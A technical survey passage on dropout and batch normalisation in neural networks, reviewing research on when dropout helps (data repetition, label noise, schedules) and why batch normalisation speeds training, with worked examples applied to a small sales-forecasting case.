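Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, searched for the best dropout rate in steps of 0.05. They trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on different fractions of ImageNet, and then trained three sizes of the same design on the full dataset. The best rate was lower with more data or a smaller network, and in some cases it was zero. This is the clearest support for the common belief that dropout helps more when data are fewer. However, every run lasted 4,000 updates, so a network trained on a tenth of the images saw each one ten times as often. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having fewer images from the effect of repeating each one more often.

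Dropout can do a lot of harm when overfitting is not the problem. In a longer run of 600 passes, the smallest transformer reached an accuracy of 76.3% without dropout and 71.5% with a constant rate of 0.1. But when Liu, Xu and colleagues used dropout for only the first 50 passes, accuracy rose to 76.7% and the final training loss fell from 3.033 to 2.991, so dropout helped the model fit its training data. They found that early in training, dropout makes the gradients from different batches more similar in direction and closer to the gradient of the whole dataset. After about 1,000 updates, it moves the batch gradients further from the full gradient.

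The improvement is small, though it is nearly three times the typical standard deviation between runs. It disappeared with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already close to the gradient over the whole dataset. A shop that fits all 85 of its training windows into one batch computes the exact gradient at every step, so it should gain nothing from this effect.

### Label noise

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied a student network with K hidden units that learns to reproduce the output of a fixed teacher network with M hidden units. Each training step uses a new random input, labelled with the teacher's output plus noise with standard deviation σ. No example is repeated, so the student cannot memorise a dataset, but every noisy label still moves its weights slightly in a wrong direction.

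Let r = 1 − p be the average share of active units and η the learning rate. Starting from zero weights, the error at first changes in proportion to

η(M/3 + σ²)(r⁴ + (K − 1)r³) − Mr².

The negative term is the progress from learning the teacher's pattern. The positive term is the damage from random variation in the inputs and labels, and M/3 + σ² is the total variance of the labels. Switching off more units reduces both terms, but the damage falls faster because it contains higher powers of r. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best active share:

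4r² + 3(K − 1)r = 2M / [η(M/3 + σ²)].

If the solution is above 1, the student network does best without dropout. With two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of η = 1, the best share of units to keep is 0.91 without label noise, 0.77 at σ = 0.3 and 0.34 at σ = 1. Adding student units or raising the learning rate also lowers this share.

Mori and Mignacco trained the same two units for longer with σ = 0.3, where noise makes up about a fifth of the label variance. The error was much lower with 68% of units active (p = 0.32) than with no dropout. Each unit's weights combine the teacher's pattern with a random error. Without dropout, both units train on the same noisy examples and develop similar errors, which add up in the output. Dropout sometimes trains one unit alone, so the errors differ more and partly cancel. Each unit matches the teacher less well than it would without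 dropout, but the two together do better.

When Mori and Mignacco optimised the learning rate as well as dropout in this model, using no dropout was best at short training times. For σ = 0.3, their formula gives a learning rate of 0.59 instead of 1. So at least early in training, dropout compensates for a learning rate that is too high.

The amount of data also matters, and it grows during training because every step uses a new example. In a simulation with moderate noise (σ = 0.7), heavier dropout was better partway through training, but lighter dropout was better by the end because too much dropout stops the units from specialising. With strong noise (σ = 1), keeping 70% of units active was still better than keeping 96% active at the end of the run. The theory assumes squared error, which many forecasters use, but it also assumes independent inputs, and overlapping windows are not independent.

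### Changing the rate during training

Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, let the active share vary over time in the same model and computed the schedule with the lowest final error. This schedule starts without dropout, while both units are quickly learning the teacher's pattern, and gradually lowers the active share once that progress levels off. With noisier labels, the phase without dropout is shorter and the active share falls more steeply. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had proposed a similar schedule for language models with limited text, with no dropout in the first pass and a dropout rate that rises with the number of passes.

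Liu, Xu and colleagues tested a late start on a larger vision transformer that did overfit. They used stochastic depth, a variant of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers. Accuracy was 77.0% without it, 81.6% with it throughout and 82.3% when it began after 50 passes through the training data. Their smallest transformer did best with dropout only at the start. Rates that rose or fell over the whole run gave 75.2% and 74.7%, which was worse than using no dropout. The best schedule added less than one point of accuracy in either network, whereas constant stochastic depth added 4.6 points in the larger one.

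The theory and the image experiments give conflicting results on whether dropout helps early in training. Mignacco and Mori update the weights after every example, which makes the gradients very noisy. If early dropout helps by steadying noisy gradients, it should help in this setting, but their best schedule starts without dropout. Their student network has two hidden units and is probably too simple to settle the question.

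### Language models with one pass or many

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models for a single pass through the data with dropout rates from 0 to 0.3. They used BERT, which fills in hidden words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next word. The models without dropout had the lowest loss on new text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Higher dropout rates did more harm. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the results worse, unlike in the small image networks. They then trained BERT on a question-answering dataset for two passes, this time with dropout at 0.1 because the model would see each example more than once.

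Overfitting returns when a model makes many passes over scarce text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens (words or parts of words). Its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose. Replacing a random 15% of the input tokens with other tokens delayed the minimum to pass 28 and lowered it to 3.841, which reduced perplexity from about 55 to 47. Replacing the tokens with a blank marker, which is closer to dropout on the inputs, gave a minimum of 3.910. Both methods add noise to the text rather than to the hidden units, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary dropout.

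Other work on repeated text supports the same conclusion. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a model's accuracy on scarce mathematical data peaked at around 50 passes and then fell sharply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computing power, the best weight decay is 30 times the standard value. But a regulariser does not replace missing data. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), even with a suitable dropout rate, models that made 256 passes through 134 million tokens did substantially worse than models trained on fresh text without dropout.

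### Sample size, capacity, noise and passes

These experiments on language models separate repetition from the length of training, which the image experiments did not. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, went further and measured what repetition costs. For a model with N parameters that makes R passes over U different tokens, they define

z = (R − 1) × N/U.

The extra loss, compared with a model trained for equally long on fresh text, was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text, or nearly proportional to z. Halving the data, doubling the model and doubling the number of extra passes each raised the extra loss by about the same amount. The formula explained 96% of the variation among models with 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes. In a second pass, each repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new ones. Chai and Xiong did not vary dropout, so their results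 don't show how much of the extra loss it would prevent.

Most of the other results fit this account. With a single pass, z is zero, and dropout only made results worse. The best dropout rate on ImageNet was higher when the network was larger or was trained on fewer images, each repeated more times. Sample size therefore matters mainly in relation to the number of weights and passes, and a small dataset alone is not a reason to use more dropout.

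Two results show the limits of the formula. The smallest vision transformer trained for 600 passes over its data, yet scored nearly five points lower with constant dropout. Its training procedure altered the images at random, so an image rarely appeared twice in exactly the same form, and the number of passes overstates the repetition. The MNIST network had far more weights per example when trained on 100 images than on 50,000, but dropout did not help it with 100. A high z means that a network is likely to overfit, but dropout may be too weak to prevent it.

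Label noise seems to matter less than repetition, although the evidence is thinner. In theory, label noise justifies dropout even in a single pass, but a lower learning rate can have the same effect early in training. The single-pass language models did best without dropout, even though the next word in a text is hard to predict. Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm on more predictable kinds of text. No experiment here varied noise, capacity, sample size and passes separately while also tuning the dropout rate, so this ranking is an inference from several partial comparisons.

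If the shop trained a network with 200 weights, about the size of the LSTM in the 2018 comparison, for 500 passes over its 85 windows, z would be about 1,200, far above anything Chai and Xiong tested. Their formula for the extra loss does not apply to sales figures, but the shop could lower z without collecting more data by using fewer weights or making fewer passes. Stopping after 50 passes would cut z to about a tenth, while adding dropout would leave it unchanged.

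## What batch normalisation does and why training gets easier

Batch normalisation usually makes the training loss fall faster, which could help or harm a forecaster with few training windows. A network that learns more in each pass through the data needs fewer passes, and repeated passes are a main cause of overfitting. But it can also fit noise in the data sooner. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the method for image recognition in *Batch Normalization*. A decade later, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, still found no consensus on why it works.

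### The computation on four numbers

Take one hidden unit and a batch of four windows. The unit's weighted sums for these windows, before the nonlinear function, are 3, 9, 11 and 17. During training, batch normalisation treats them as follows:

1. Compute their mean, 10, and their variance, (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25. The standard deviation is 5.
2. Subtract the mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation. This gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.
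3. Multiply by a scale γ and add a shift β. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the results are −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

Batch normalisation computes y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where μ and σ² are the batch mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every unit has its own γ and β, which are adjusted during training along with the weights. Setting γ = 5 and β = 10 would restore the original four values, so the network can undo the normalisation if that lowers the loss.

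The gradient calculation has to include the dependence of μ and σ on the weights. Otherwise, as Ioffe and Szegedy describe, a training step raises the unit's constant b but leaves the loss the same, because subtracting the mean cancels the change. The next step raises b again, and b grows without limit. In practice, networks with batch normalisation drop b and use β instead.

When the trained network is used, a forecast should not depend on which other windows are in the batch. The software therefore keeps averages of the batch means and variances during training and uses these stored values afterwards. Suppose the stored mean is 12 and the stored standard deviation is 6. A weighted sum of 17, which became 1.4 in the training batch, now becomes 0.83. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the whole operation is y = x/3 − 3, which the forecaster can merge into the unit's weights and constant. A plain network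 with suitable weights could therefore compute anything that a trained network with batch normalisation can, so any advantage comes from the training.

Layer normalisation applies the same arithmetic across the units of a layer, one window at a time. Suppose four units have weighted sums of 3, 9, 11 and 17 for a single window. The mean is again 10 and the standard deviation 5, so the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and each unit then applies its own γ and β. The calculation uses no other windows, so it is the same in training and in use and works with a batch of one. Batch normalisation of a fully connected layer fails with a batch of one, because a single value equals its own mean and always becomes 0.

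Layer normalisation has a drawback too, because it discards the overall scale of each window. If the four sums were 30, 90, 110 and 170, the normalised values would not change. Ioffe and Szegedy chose to normalise over the batch partly to keep this information.

### The original explanation and the speed-up

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation helps by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer's inputs come from earlier layers, whose weights change at every training step, so the layer must keep adapting to a changing distribution of inputs. They argued that fixing the mean and variance of these inputs would remove much of the change. As evidence, they trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, with and without batch normalisation. The normalised network was more accurate, and the inputs to a typical unit in its last hidden layer were much more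 stable during training. But batch normalisation could have caused both the higher accuracy and the greater stability without one causing the other.

Their main results came from an ImageNet network with 13.6 million parameters.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
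| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 14 times fewer training steps, comes from the third row, which also included removing dropout, cutting the penalty on squared weights to a fifth and distorting the training images less. Batch normalisation alone made training 2.3 times faster. It also made the higher learning rate possible. Without it, the network's weights grew too large for the computer to represent when Ioffe and Szegedy raised the rate fivefold.

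### A test with shifting noise

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the original explanation by deliberately making each layer's inputs unstable. They trained a plain stack of convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. After each normalisation, they shifted every unit by up to roughly half a standard deviation and stretched its values by up to roughly a quarter, drawing new random amounts at every training step. The distributions then moved more than in a network without batch normalisation, yet the network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than one without it. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all.

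They also measured how much a layer's gradient changes after the earlier layers are updated, which is closer to what could slow training. The gradients changed at least as much in networks with batch normalisation as in those without it. In a 25-layer linear network without batch normalisation, they barely changed. With it, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated, but the loss still fell much faster.

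These results are strong evidence against the idea that batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They do not rule out a weaker version of the idea. Each normalisation removes most of the shift added in the layer before, so the noise cannot build up from layer to layer as it can in the plain network.

### Smoothness and the conditions of the proof

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. A smoother loss allows a larger learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient to give the step. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½hw², where w is a weight and h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. The weight approaches the minimum only if η is less than 2/h, so halving the curvature doubles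 this limit.

In their CIFAR-10 network, the gradient changed far less along the direction of a step when they used batch normalisation, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. They also proved a result about the size of the gradient. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output for example i, let x̂ᵢ be the normalised value, and let m be the batch size. The squared length of the gradient with respect to the unit's weighted sums is then

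(γ²/σ²) × [Σgᵢ² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²/m].

Without batch normalisation it would be just Σgᵢ². If only the output for the first of the four windows affects the loss, so that g = (1, 0, 0, 0), the bracket is 1 − 1/4 − 1.4²/4 = 0.26. The first subtracted term removes the part of the gradient that would raise all four sums together, and the second removes the part that would spread them further apart. Normalisation cancels both changes, so neither affects the loss.

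The factor γ²/σ² can either shrink the gradient further or enlarge it. With γ = 2 and σ = 5, the factor is 0.16 and shrinks the gradient further. If the four sums were ten times closer together, σ would be 0.5, the factor would be 16, and the gradient would be about twice as long as without batch normalisation. Santurkar and colleagues point out that σ tends to be large in practice.

The proof also covers only a narrow case. It compares two networks with identical weights at one moment in training, one of which has a single batch normalisation layer after one fully connected layer, and it holds γ and β constant. It extends from the weighted sums to the weights only as a worst-case bound over inputs of limited size. The companion result on curvature also requires that the loss curve upwards along the gradient and that the gradient be positively correlated with the normalised values. Santurkar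 and colleagues consider both conditions mild.

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, object that the analysis considers only the direction of greatest curvature, and that smoothing can at best improve the constant in the convergence rate, not the type of convergence. This is correct, but a large improvement in the constant would be enough for most people who train networks. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, provide independent support for the smoothness account. They used a different mathematical approach and also found that batch normalisation reduces the greatest curvature, as measured by the Fisher information matrix. They derived the largest learning rate at which training should still converge, and their experiments supported the prediction.

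Other normalisation methods can also smooth the loss. Santurkar and colleagues tried dividing by the average absolute value or by the largest value instead of the standard deviation. These versions shifted the distributions more than using no normalisation, yet they smoothed the loss and sped up training about as well as batch normalisation did.

### A counterexample on initialisation

Santurkar and colleagues also claimed to have proved that batch normalisation gives training a better start by bringing the nearest optimum closer to the initial weights. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, disproved this with a single linear unit and three training examples. The inputs are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the values to predict are 2, 5 and 13. Without batch normalisation or a constant term, the best weights are (1, 3).

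If training starts from those weights, (1, 3), the plain unit is already at its optimum but the normalised unit is not. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the gradient of the normalised unit's loss there is not zero. This contradicts the claimed result, which would require both units to be at an optimum. The normalised unit's optimal weights are the positive multiples of (5, 3), and the nearest of these, about (2.06, 1.24), is 2.06 away.

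The original proof relied on the false assumption that weights which are optimal without batch normalisation stay optimal with it. One counterexample refutes the claim about every possible starting point, but it does not show that batch normalisation gives a worse start in typical networks. It also does not affect the smoothness results.

### Larger learning rates

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues give the most practical account in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018). They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Residual networks have skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. With batch normalisation, the network trained well at a learning rate of 0.1 in 165 passes through the training data. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001 and make about 2,400 passes, and the final accuracy was lower.

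They then trained the normalised network at a learning rate of 0.0001. Its test accuracy was no better than that of the plain network, and the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger than at 0.1. So in this experiment most of the benefit, including the better generalisation, came from the higher learning rate and not from normalisation itself.

Without batch normalisation, the network failed at high learning rates because its outputs grew from layer to layer. During a step that made training diverge, the means and variances in the later layers were orders of magnitude larger than in the early ones. Batch normalisation resets the means and variances at every layer. Normalising only once, after the last residual block, allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two thirds of the accuracy improvement from full batch normalisation.

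Without batch normalisation, shallower networks could train at higher learning rates, as expected if growth across layers is the problem. The highest usable rate was 0.0001 with 110 layers, 0.01 with 56 and 0.1 with 32. The 32-layer network could therefore train at the same rate as the 110-layer network with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation also worked in the 110-layer network, which reached 91.7% accuracy at a rate of 0.01 but only 85.4% at 0.1.

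Bjorck and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to noise in the gradient. The variance that random batches add to each step is at most proportional to η²/m, where η is the learning rate and m is the batch size. A higher learning rate therefore adds noise, which may lead training to flatter solutions. A shop that trains on all 85 of its data windows in one batch cannot benefit in this way, because its gradient has no such noise.

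### Length and direction

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length of a unit's weight vector, so the weights determine only a direction and γ replaces the length. Kohler and colleagues asked whether separating length from direction could speed up training by itself. For a classifier with a linear boundary and normally distributed inputs, they proved that a method based on this separation reduces the error by a constant factor per step, which is faster than the known guarantees for ordinary gradient descent.

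Unlike ordinary batch normalisation, however, their method adapts its step size and searches for the best length at every step. In their experiments, a version with fixed step sizes performed about the same as plain gradient descent. The split therefore seems to help mainly when the training method makes use of it. For the simplest neural forecaster, a linear model trained on squared error, even the adaptive version has only the same order of convergence as plain gradient descent.

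### Weight scale and weight decay

Because batch normalisation cancels the length of the weight vector, doubling all the weights into a unit leaves its output unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that this doubling also halves the gradient. The step is then half as long and the weight vector twice as long, so the direction of the weights changes only a quarter as much. In general, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

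This makes the learning rate partly self-correcting. Scaling the weights w does not change the loss, so the gradient g is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, each step with learning rate η increases ‖w‖² by η²‖g‖². If the learning rate is too high, ‖w‖ grows quickly and the effective rate falls. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) analyses this mechanism and notes that it also occurs with layer normalisation.

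The same insensitivity to the scale of the weights changes what weight decay does. Weight decay subtracts ηλw from the weights at each step, where λ sets its strength. In a plain network, this pushes the forecast function towards a simpler one. In a normalised layer, shorter weights give the same output, so the decay doesn't directly constrain the function and only raises the effective learning rate. Eventually the growth of ‖w‖² from the gradient, η²‖g‖², balances the shrinkage from the decay, about 2ηλ‖w‖². Each step then changes the weights by a fraction η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ) of their length. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 1% per step.

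A forecaster who adds batch normalisation to a network with weight decay may therefore weaken the decay's regularising effect without noticing. The decay still regularises the output layer, which usually has no normalisation after it, and also γ if the software applies decay to it.

### Exploding gradients in deep networks

Ioffe and Szegedy expected batch normalisation to keep the size of gradients roughly constant from layer to layer. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved that, at the start of training, it instead makes gradients grow from layer to layer in wide, fully connected networks without skip connections. With large batches and the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer from the output back to the input. The gradient is about 14,000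 times longer after 50 layers, but only 1.8 times longer after three. Growth is faster with small batches. By their formula, the squared length grows by a factor of about 1.8 per layer with eight examples per batch and 3.1 with four.

In experiments on MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers could not be trained at any batch size. Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite exploding gradients because the first step corrected the problem. The huge gradients made the weights in the early layers very large, which made the later gradients for those weights small.

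This theory is compatible with the smoothness result. Santurkar and colleagues add one normalisation layer to a network, whereas Yang and colleagues stack many, and the gradient growth comes from the stacking. Skip connections largely solve the problem. In *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020), every normalisation method tested avoided exploding gradients in a residual network. In the same study, deeper networks without skip connections still needed normalisation.

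### Training without normalisation layers

If normalisation helps mainly by keeping values in a range where training is stable, other methods should be able to do the same. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers in transformers with the function tanh(αx), followed by the usual scale and shift, where α is one learned number per layer. With α = 0.1, the four values 3, 9, 11 and 17 become 0.29, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.94. The function compresses large values without computing a mean or variance. In most of their tests on images, text and speech, the modified transformers did as well as the originals or slightly better. These were large models, so the results are weak evidence about small forecasters, but they show that deep networks can train well without batch or layer statistics.

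### Shallow networks

Much of the case for batch normalisation concerns deep networks, but networks for short series often have only one to three hidden layers. With so few layers, outputs have less opportunity to grow, and exploding gradients are not a serious problem. Potgieter and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation, tuning the settings for each. A small convolutional network on MNIST scored 99.20% with it and 99.15% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 scored 86.0% with it and 79.4% without. These results fit the idea that batch normalisation helps more in deeper networks, but MNIST is also much easier than CIFAR-10 and leaves little room for improvement.

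Well-scaled inputs help at any depth. The shop whose sales vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10 could fit a linear model with one lag and a constant. On the raw figures, the squared loss curves about ten billion times more in one direction than in the other, and a learning rate small enough for the steep direction makes almost no progress in the flat one. If the shop first subtracts the mean of the training months and divides by their standard deviation, the curvature is the same in every direction. It only has to do this once, before training. Batch normalisation extends the same idea to the hidden layers, where a shallow network has less to gain.

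Batch normalisation also makes a layer's output insensitive to the scale of its weights, whatever the network's depth. This makes the choice of learning rate less critical, which saves some tuning, but it also weakens weight decay, which matters more when data are scarce. Smoothing the loss surface can help even a single layer, but the faster training it allows matters little when a full run over 85 windows takes seconds.

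Recurrent networks are a partial exception. A one-layer recurrent network with a look-back of 24 months applies that layer 24 times in a row, so values and gradients can grow or vanish across time steps much as they do across the layers of a deep network.

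## Batch-statistic noise, and combining dropout with batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is mainly a training aid, but it can also regularise, because its output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch. In the previous section's example, a hidden unit's weighted sums for four windows were 3, 9, 11 and 17, and the last window's normalised value was 1.4. If that window had been in a batch with windows whose sums were 15, 19 and 21, the mean would have been 18, the standard deviation about 2.2 and the normalised value −0.45. Training programs usually reshuffle the examples before each pass, so the other windows in the batch change and a window's normalised value varies at random. Later layers therefore cannot rely on its exact value, much as they cannot rely on any single unit under dropout.

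### The size of the noise

With m independent examples in a batch, the batch mean has variance σ²/m, so it typically differs from the true mean by 1/√m standard deviations. That is 35% of a standard deviation with eight examples and 9% with 128. If the sums are normally distributed, the batch standard deviation is typically off by about 25% with eight examples and 6% with 128.

With batches of size m, the error in the batch mean adds about as much variance to a normalised value as dropout with p = 1/(m + 1). Batches of eight are therefore comparable to a dropout rate of 11%, and batches of 128 to a rate below 1%. Dropout draws a separate mask for each unit, so its noise largely averages out over redundant units such as 24 identical lags, but the error in the batch mean does not, because it is the same for all 24.

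A shop that trains on all 85 windows in one batch gets no batch noise, because each window is always normalised with the same other windows. With random batches of 17, the batch mean would typically differ from the mean of all 85 windows by about 22% of a standard deviation.

Overlapping windows increase the noise if the program fills each batch with neighbouring windows. If the values in a batch of m windows each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of c, the variance of their mean is σ²(1 + (m − 1)c)/m. With c = 0.5, the typical error is 75% of a standard deviation for eight windows and 71% for 128, so larger batches hardly help. Shuffling removes most of this extra noise, but it only brings the batch means closer to the training mean, which can itself be far from the long-run mean. For a series with a lag-one correlation of 0.9, ten years of monthly data estimate the mean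 about as precisely as six independent values. The stored mean of a unit that passes on a single lagged value is then typically 1/√6, or 41%, of a standard deviation from the long-run mean, however the program forms its batches.

### A penalty on the scale

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, worked out what the noise does to the loss. They treated the batch mean and standard deviation as random and averaged over them, as the earlier derivation for dropout averaged over masks. For a single layer whose units are independent, this gives approximately

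expected loss = loss with fixed statistics + ζγ²,

where γ is the unit's learned scale and ζ is proportional to 1/m. So batch noise acts like a penalty on large scales, and the penalty halves when the batch size doubles.

They checked the formula on a linear model with 4,096 inputs, trained on data from a noisy linear rule. Without regularisation, the test error rises sharply when there are about as many examples as weights, because the model fits the noise exactly. Batch normalisation with m = 32 prevented this, and its error matched the prediction for a penalty of ζ = 1/(2m), about 0.016. But the best penalty in this test was 0.25, sixteen times as strong. The formula gives that strength only for batches of two, where the approximation is doubtful.

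Luo and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Batches of 1,024 gave worse validation results than batches of 128, and a dropout rate of 0.1 after each residual block made up much of the difference. This fits the idea that large batches remove a regulariser that dropout can replace. Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that batch normalisation reduces the need for dropout, which is compatible with this result if that need depends on batch size. But changing the batch size also changes the noise in the gradient, and Luo and colleagues only partly controlled for this by scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

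Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, separated the two effects. They trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, computing each gradient from 1,024 images but normalising the images in groups of 2 to 1,024. The network fitted the training images steadily worse as the groups got smaller, but validation error was lowest with groups of 32 to 128, so a moderate amount of batch noise acted as a regulariser.

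Regression, where the network predicts numbers instead of classes, provides similar evidence. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018) used VGG-16, a pretrained image network, to estimate head angles from photographs. Adding batch normalisation before the output layer raised the training MSE from about 2.5 to 4.4 but cut the test MSE from about 37 to 19. On their three other datasets it lowered both errors, so there it also helped training. Their batches held 128 images, for which the batch noise should be small, so part of the improvement on head angles may have another cause.

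Practitioners can add this regularisation directly instead of relying on the batch size. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) tried weight decay on γ and the shift β. It helped only in certain architectures, such as residual networks, and on tasks where the model already overfitted. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, added random noise after normalisation and a step that makes each unit's values closer to normally distributed. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62.0% to 65.8%, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the noise.

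### When stored statistics differ from batch statistics

Very small batches cause a separate problem. Yuxin Wu and Kaiming He found in 2018 that batch normalisation does badly on ImageNet with batches of two. In Wu and Johnson's experiments, validation error was 35.5% with groups of two and about 23.5% with groups of 32. Most of the difference arose after training, when the network switched from batch statistics to stored ones. Computing the stored statistics more accurately removed 3.5 points of error. Normalising the validation images by their own batch statistics removed about another 6.5, leaving a gap of less than three points.

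Stored statistics can be inaccurate because software usually updates them as a moving average:

stored value ← λ × stored value + (1 − λ) × batch value.

The running average lags behind the current weights because it includes batches from earlier versions of the network. After only a few updates, it also includes much of its arbitrary starting value. If the shop makes 20 passes with all its windows in one batch, the starting value still has a weight of 12% at λ = 0.9 and 82% at λ = 0.99, both common settings. The remedy is to freeze the trained network, run the training data through it and average the statistics afresh. Wu and Johnson needed 1,000 to 10,000 images for a good estimate, whereas the shop can use all 85 windows.

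Statistics that are accurate for the training data can still be wrong for new data. Wu and Johnson tested an ImageNet network on photographs with altered contrast, and its error was 40.8%. When they recomputed the stored statistics on other photographs with the same alteration, without changing the weights, the error fell to 33.1%. On ordinary validation photographs, recomputing the statistics raised the error from 23.4% to 23.8%. A sales series whose level has risen since the training period poses a similar problem, but a forecaster may have only a few recent months to recompute the statistics from.

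### Information from other examples

Batch statistics can also carry useful information from one example to another. The network may learn to rely on this information in training and then lose it at test time. This can happen in object detection, where the network classifies many overlapping regions of the same photograph. When Wu and Johnson normalised the regions of one photograph together in training and used stored statistics at test time, the detector scored 30.7 on a standard accuracy measure. It scored 41.5 when they used batch statistics at test time too, and a detector without normalisation in these layers scored 41.1. Wu and Johnson attribute the lower score with stored statistics to overfitting to patterns within the batch.

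Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, showed that such communication is possible in a simple setting. They trained a convolutional network to take a sequence of pure noise and output each point's position in it. Without normalisation, the network can do this only near the two ends, where its filters reach the edge. With batch normalisation and batches of four, it also learned positions far from the ends. The shared means and standard deviations were the only new route for the information. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that losing this route partly explains why networks trained on small batches do badly with stored statistics. In a related experiment with another kind of normalisation, two sequences had to overlap by about half their length before the network could tell them apart.

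Overlapping forecasting windows might create a similar leak. Suppose one window looks back over months 1–24 to predict months 25–36. A window that starts 12 months later looks back over months 13–36, which include every value the first window has to predict. If both are in the same batch, those values affect the batch mean and, through it, the first window's forecast. No one appears to have tested whether networks learn to exploit this. Larger shuffled batches should make it harder, because each window then has less influence on the mean.

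### Dropout before batch normalisation

Dropout creates another mismatch if a batch normalisation layer comes after it. Let a unit's output have mean c and variance v. Dropout leaves the mean at c but raises the average square from c² + v to (c² + v)/(1 − p). The variance in training is therefore

(c² + v)/(1 − p) − c² = (v + pc²)/(1 − p).

At inference, dropout is off and the variance returns to v. For a unit with mean zero and p = 0.5, the normalisation layer has stored a variance of 2v from training, so it divides by √(2v). The standard deviation of its outputs is then 1/√2, or 0.71, of what the next layers received in training. A non-zero mean widens the gap, and for a ReLU unit with a standard normal input and the same p, the ratio is 0.64.

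Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, described this mismatch and proposed recomputing the stored variances with dropout off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, named it variance shift and measured how much it reduced accuracy in four image networks. The table gives the networks' percentage test errors on CIFAR-100 at p = 0.5.

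| Position of dropout | PreResNet | DenseNet | ResNeXt | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 23.73 | 22.58 | 17.78 | 19.17 |
| Directly before the last normalisation in each block | 32.45 | 31.45 | 19.04 | 21.08 |
| The same, with stored statistics recomputed | 26.57 | 26.98 | 18.24 | 20.70 |
| Before the last convolution in each block | 25.50 | 25.00 | 19.33 | 19.48 |
| After all normalisation layers | 23.76 | 23.49 | 18.26 | 19.25 |

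Dropout directly before normalisation raised the error by nearly nine points in two networks. Recomputing the stored statistics removed half to two thirds of the added error in three networks, but only a fifth in Wide ResNet. The wrong stored values therefore cause much of the added error, but probably not all of it. None of the dropout positions in the table beat training without dropout, though dropout at a lower rate after all normalisation layers sometimes did. At p = 0.1, dropout in that position cut DenseNet's error to 21.86%.

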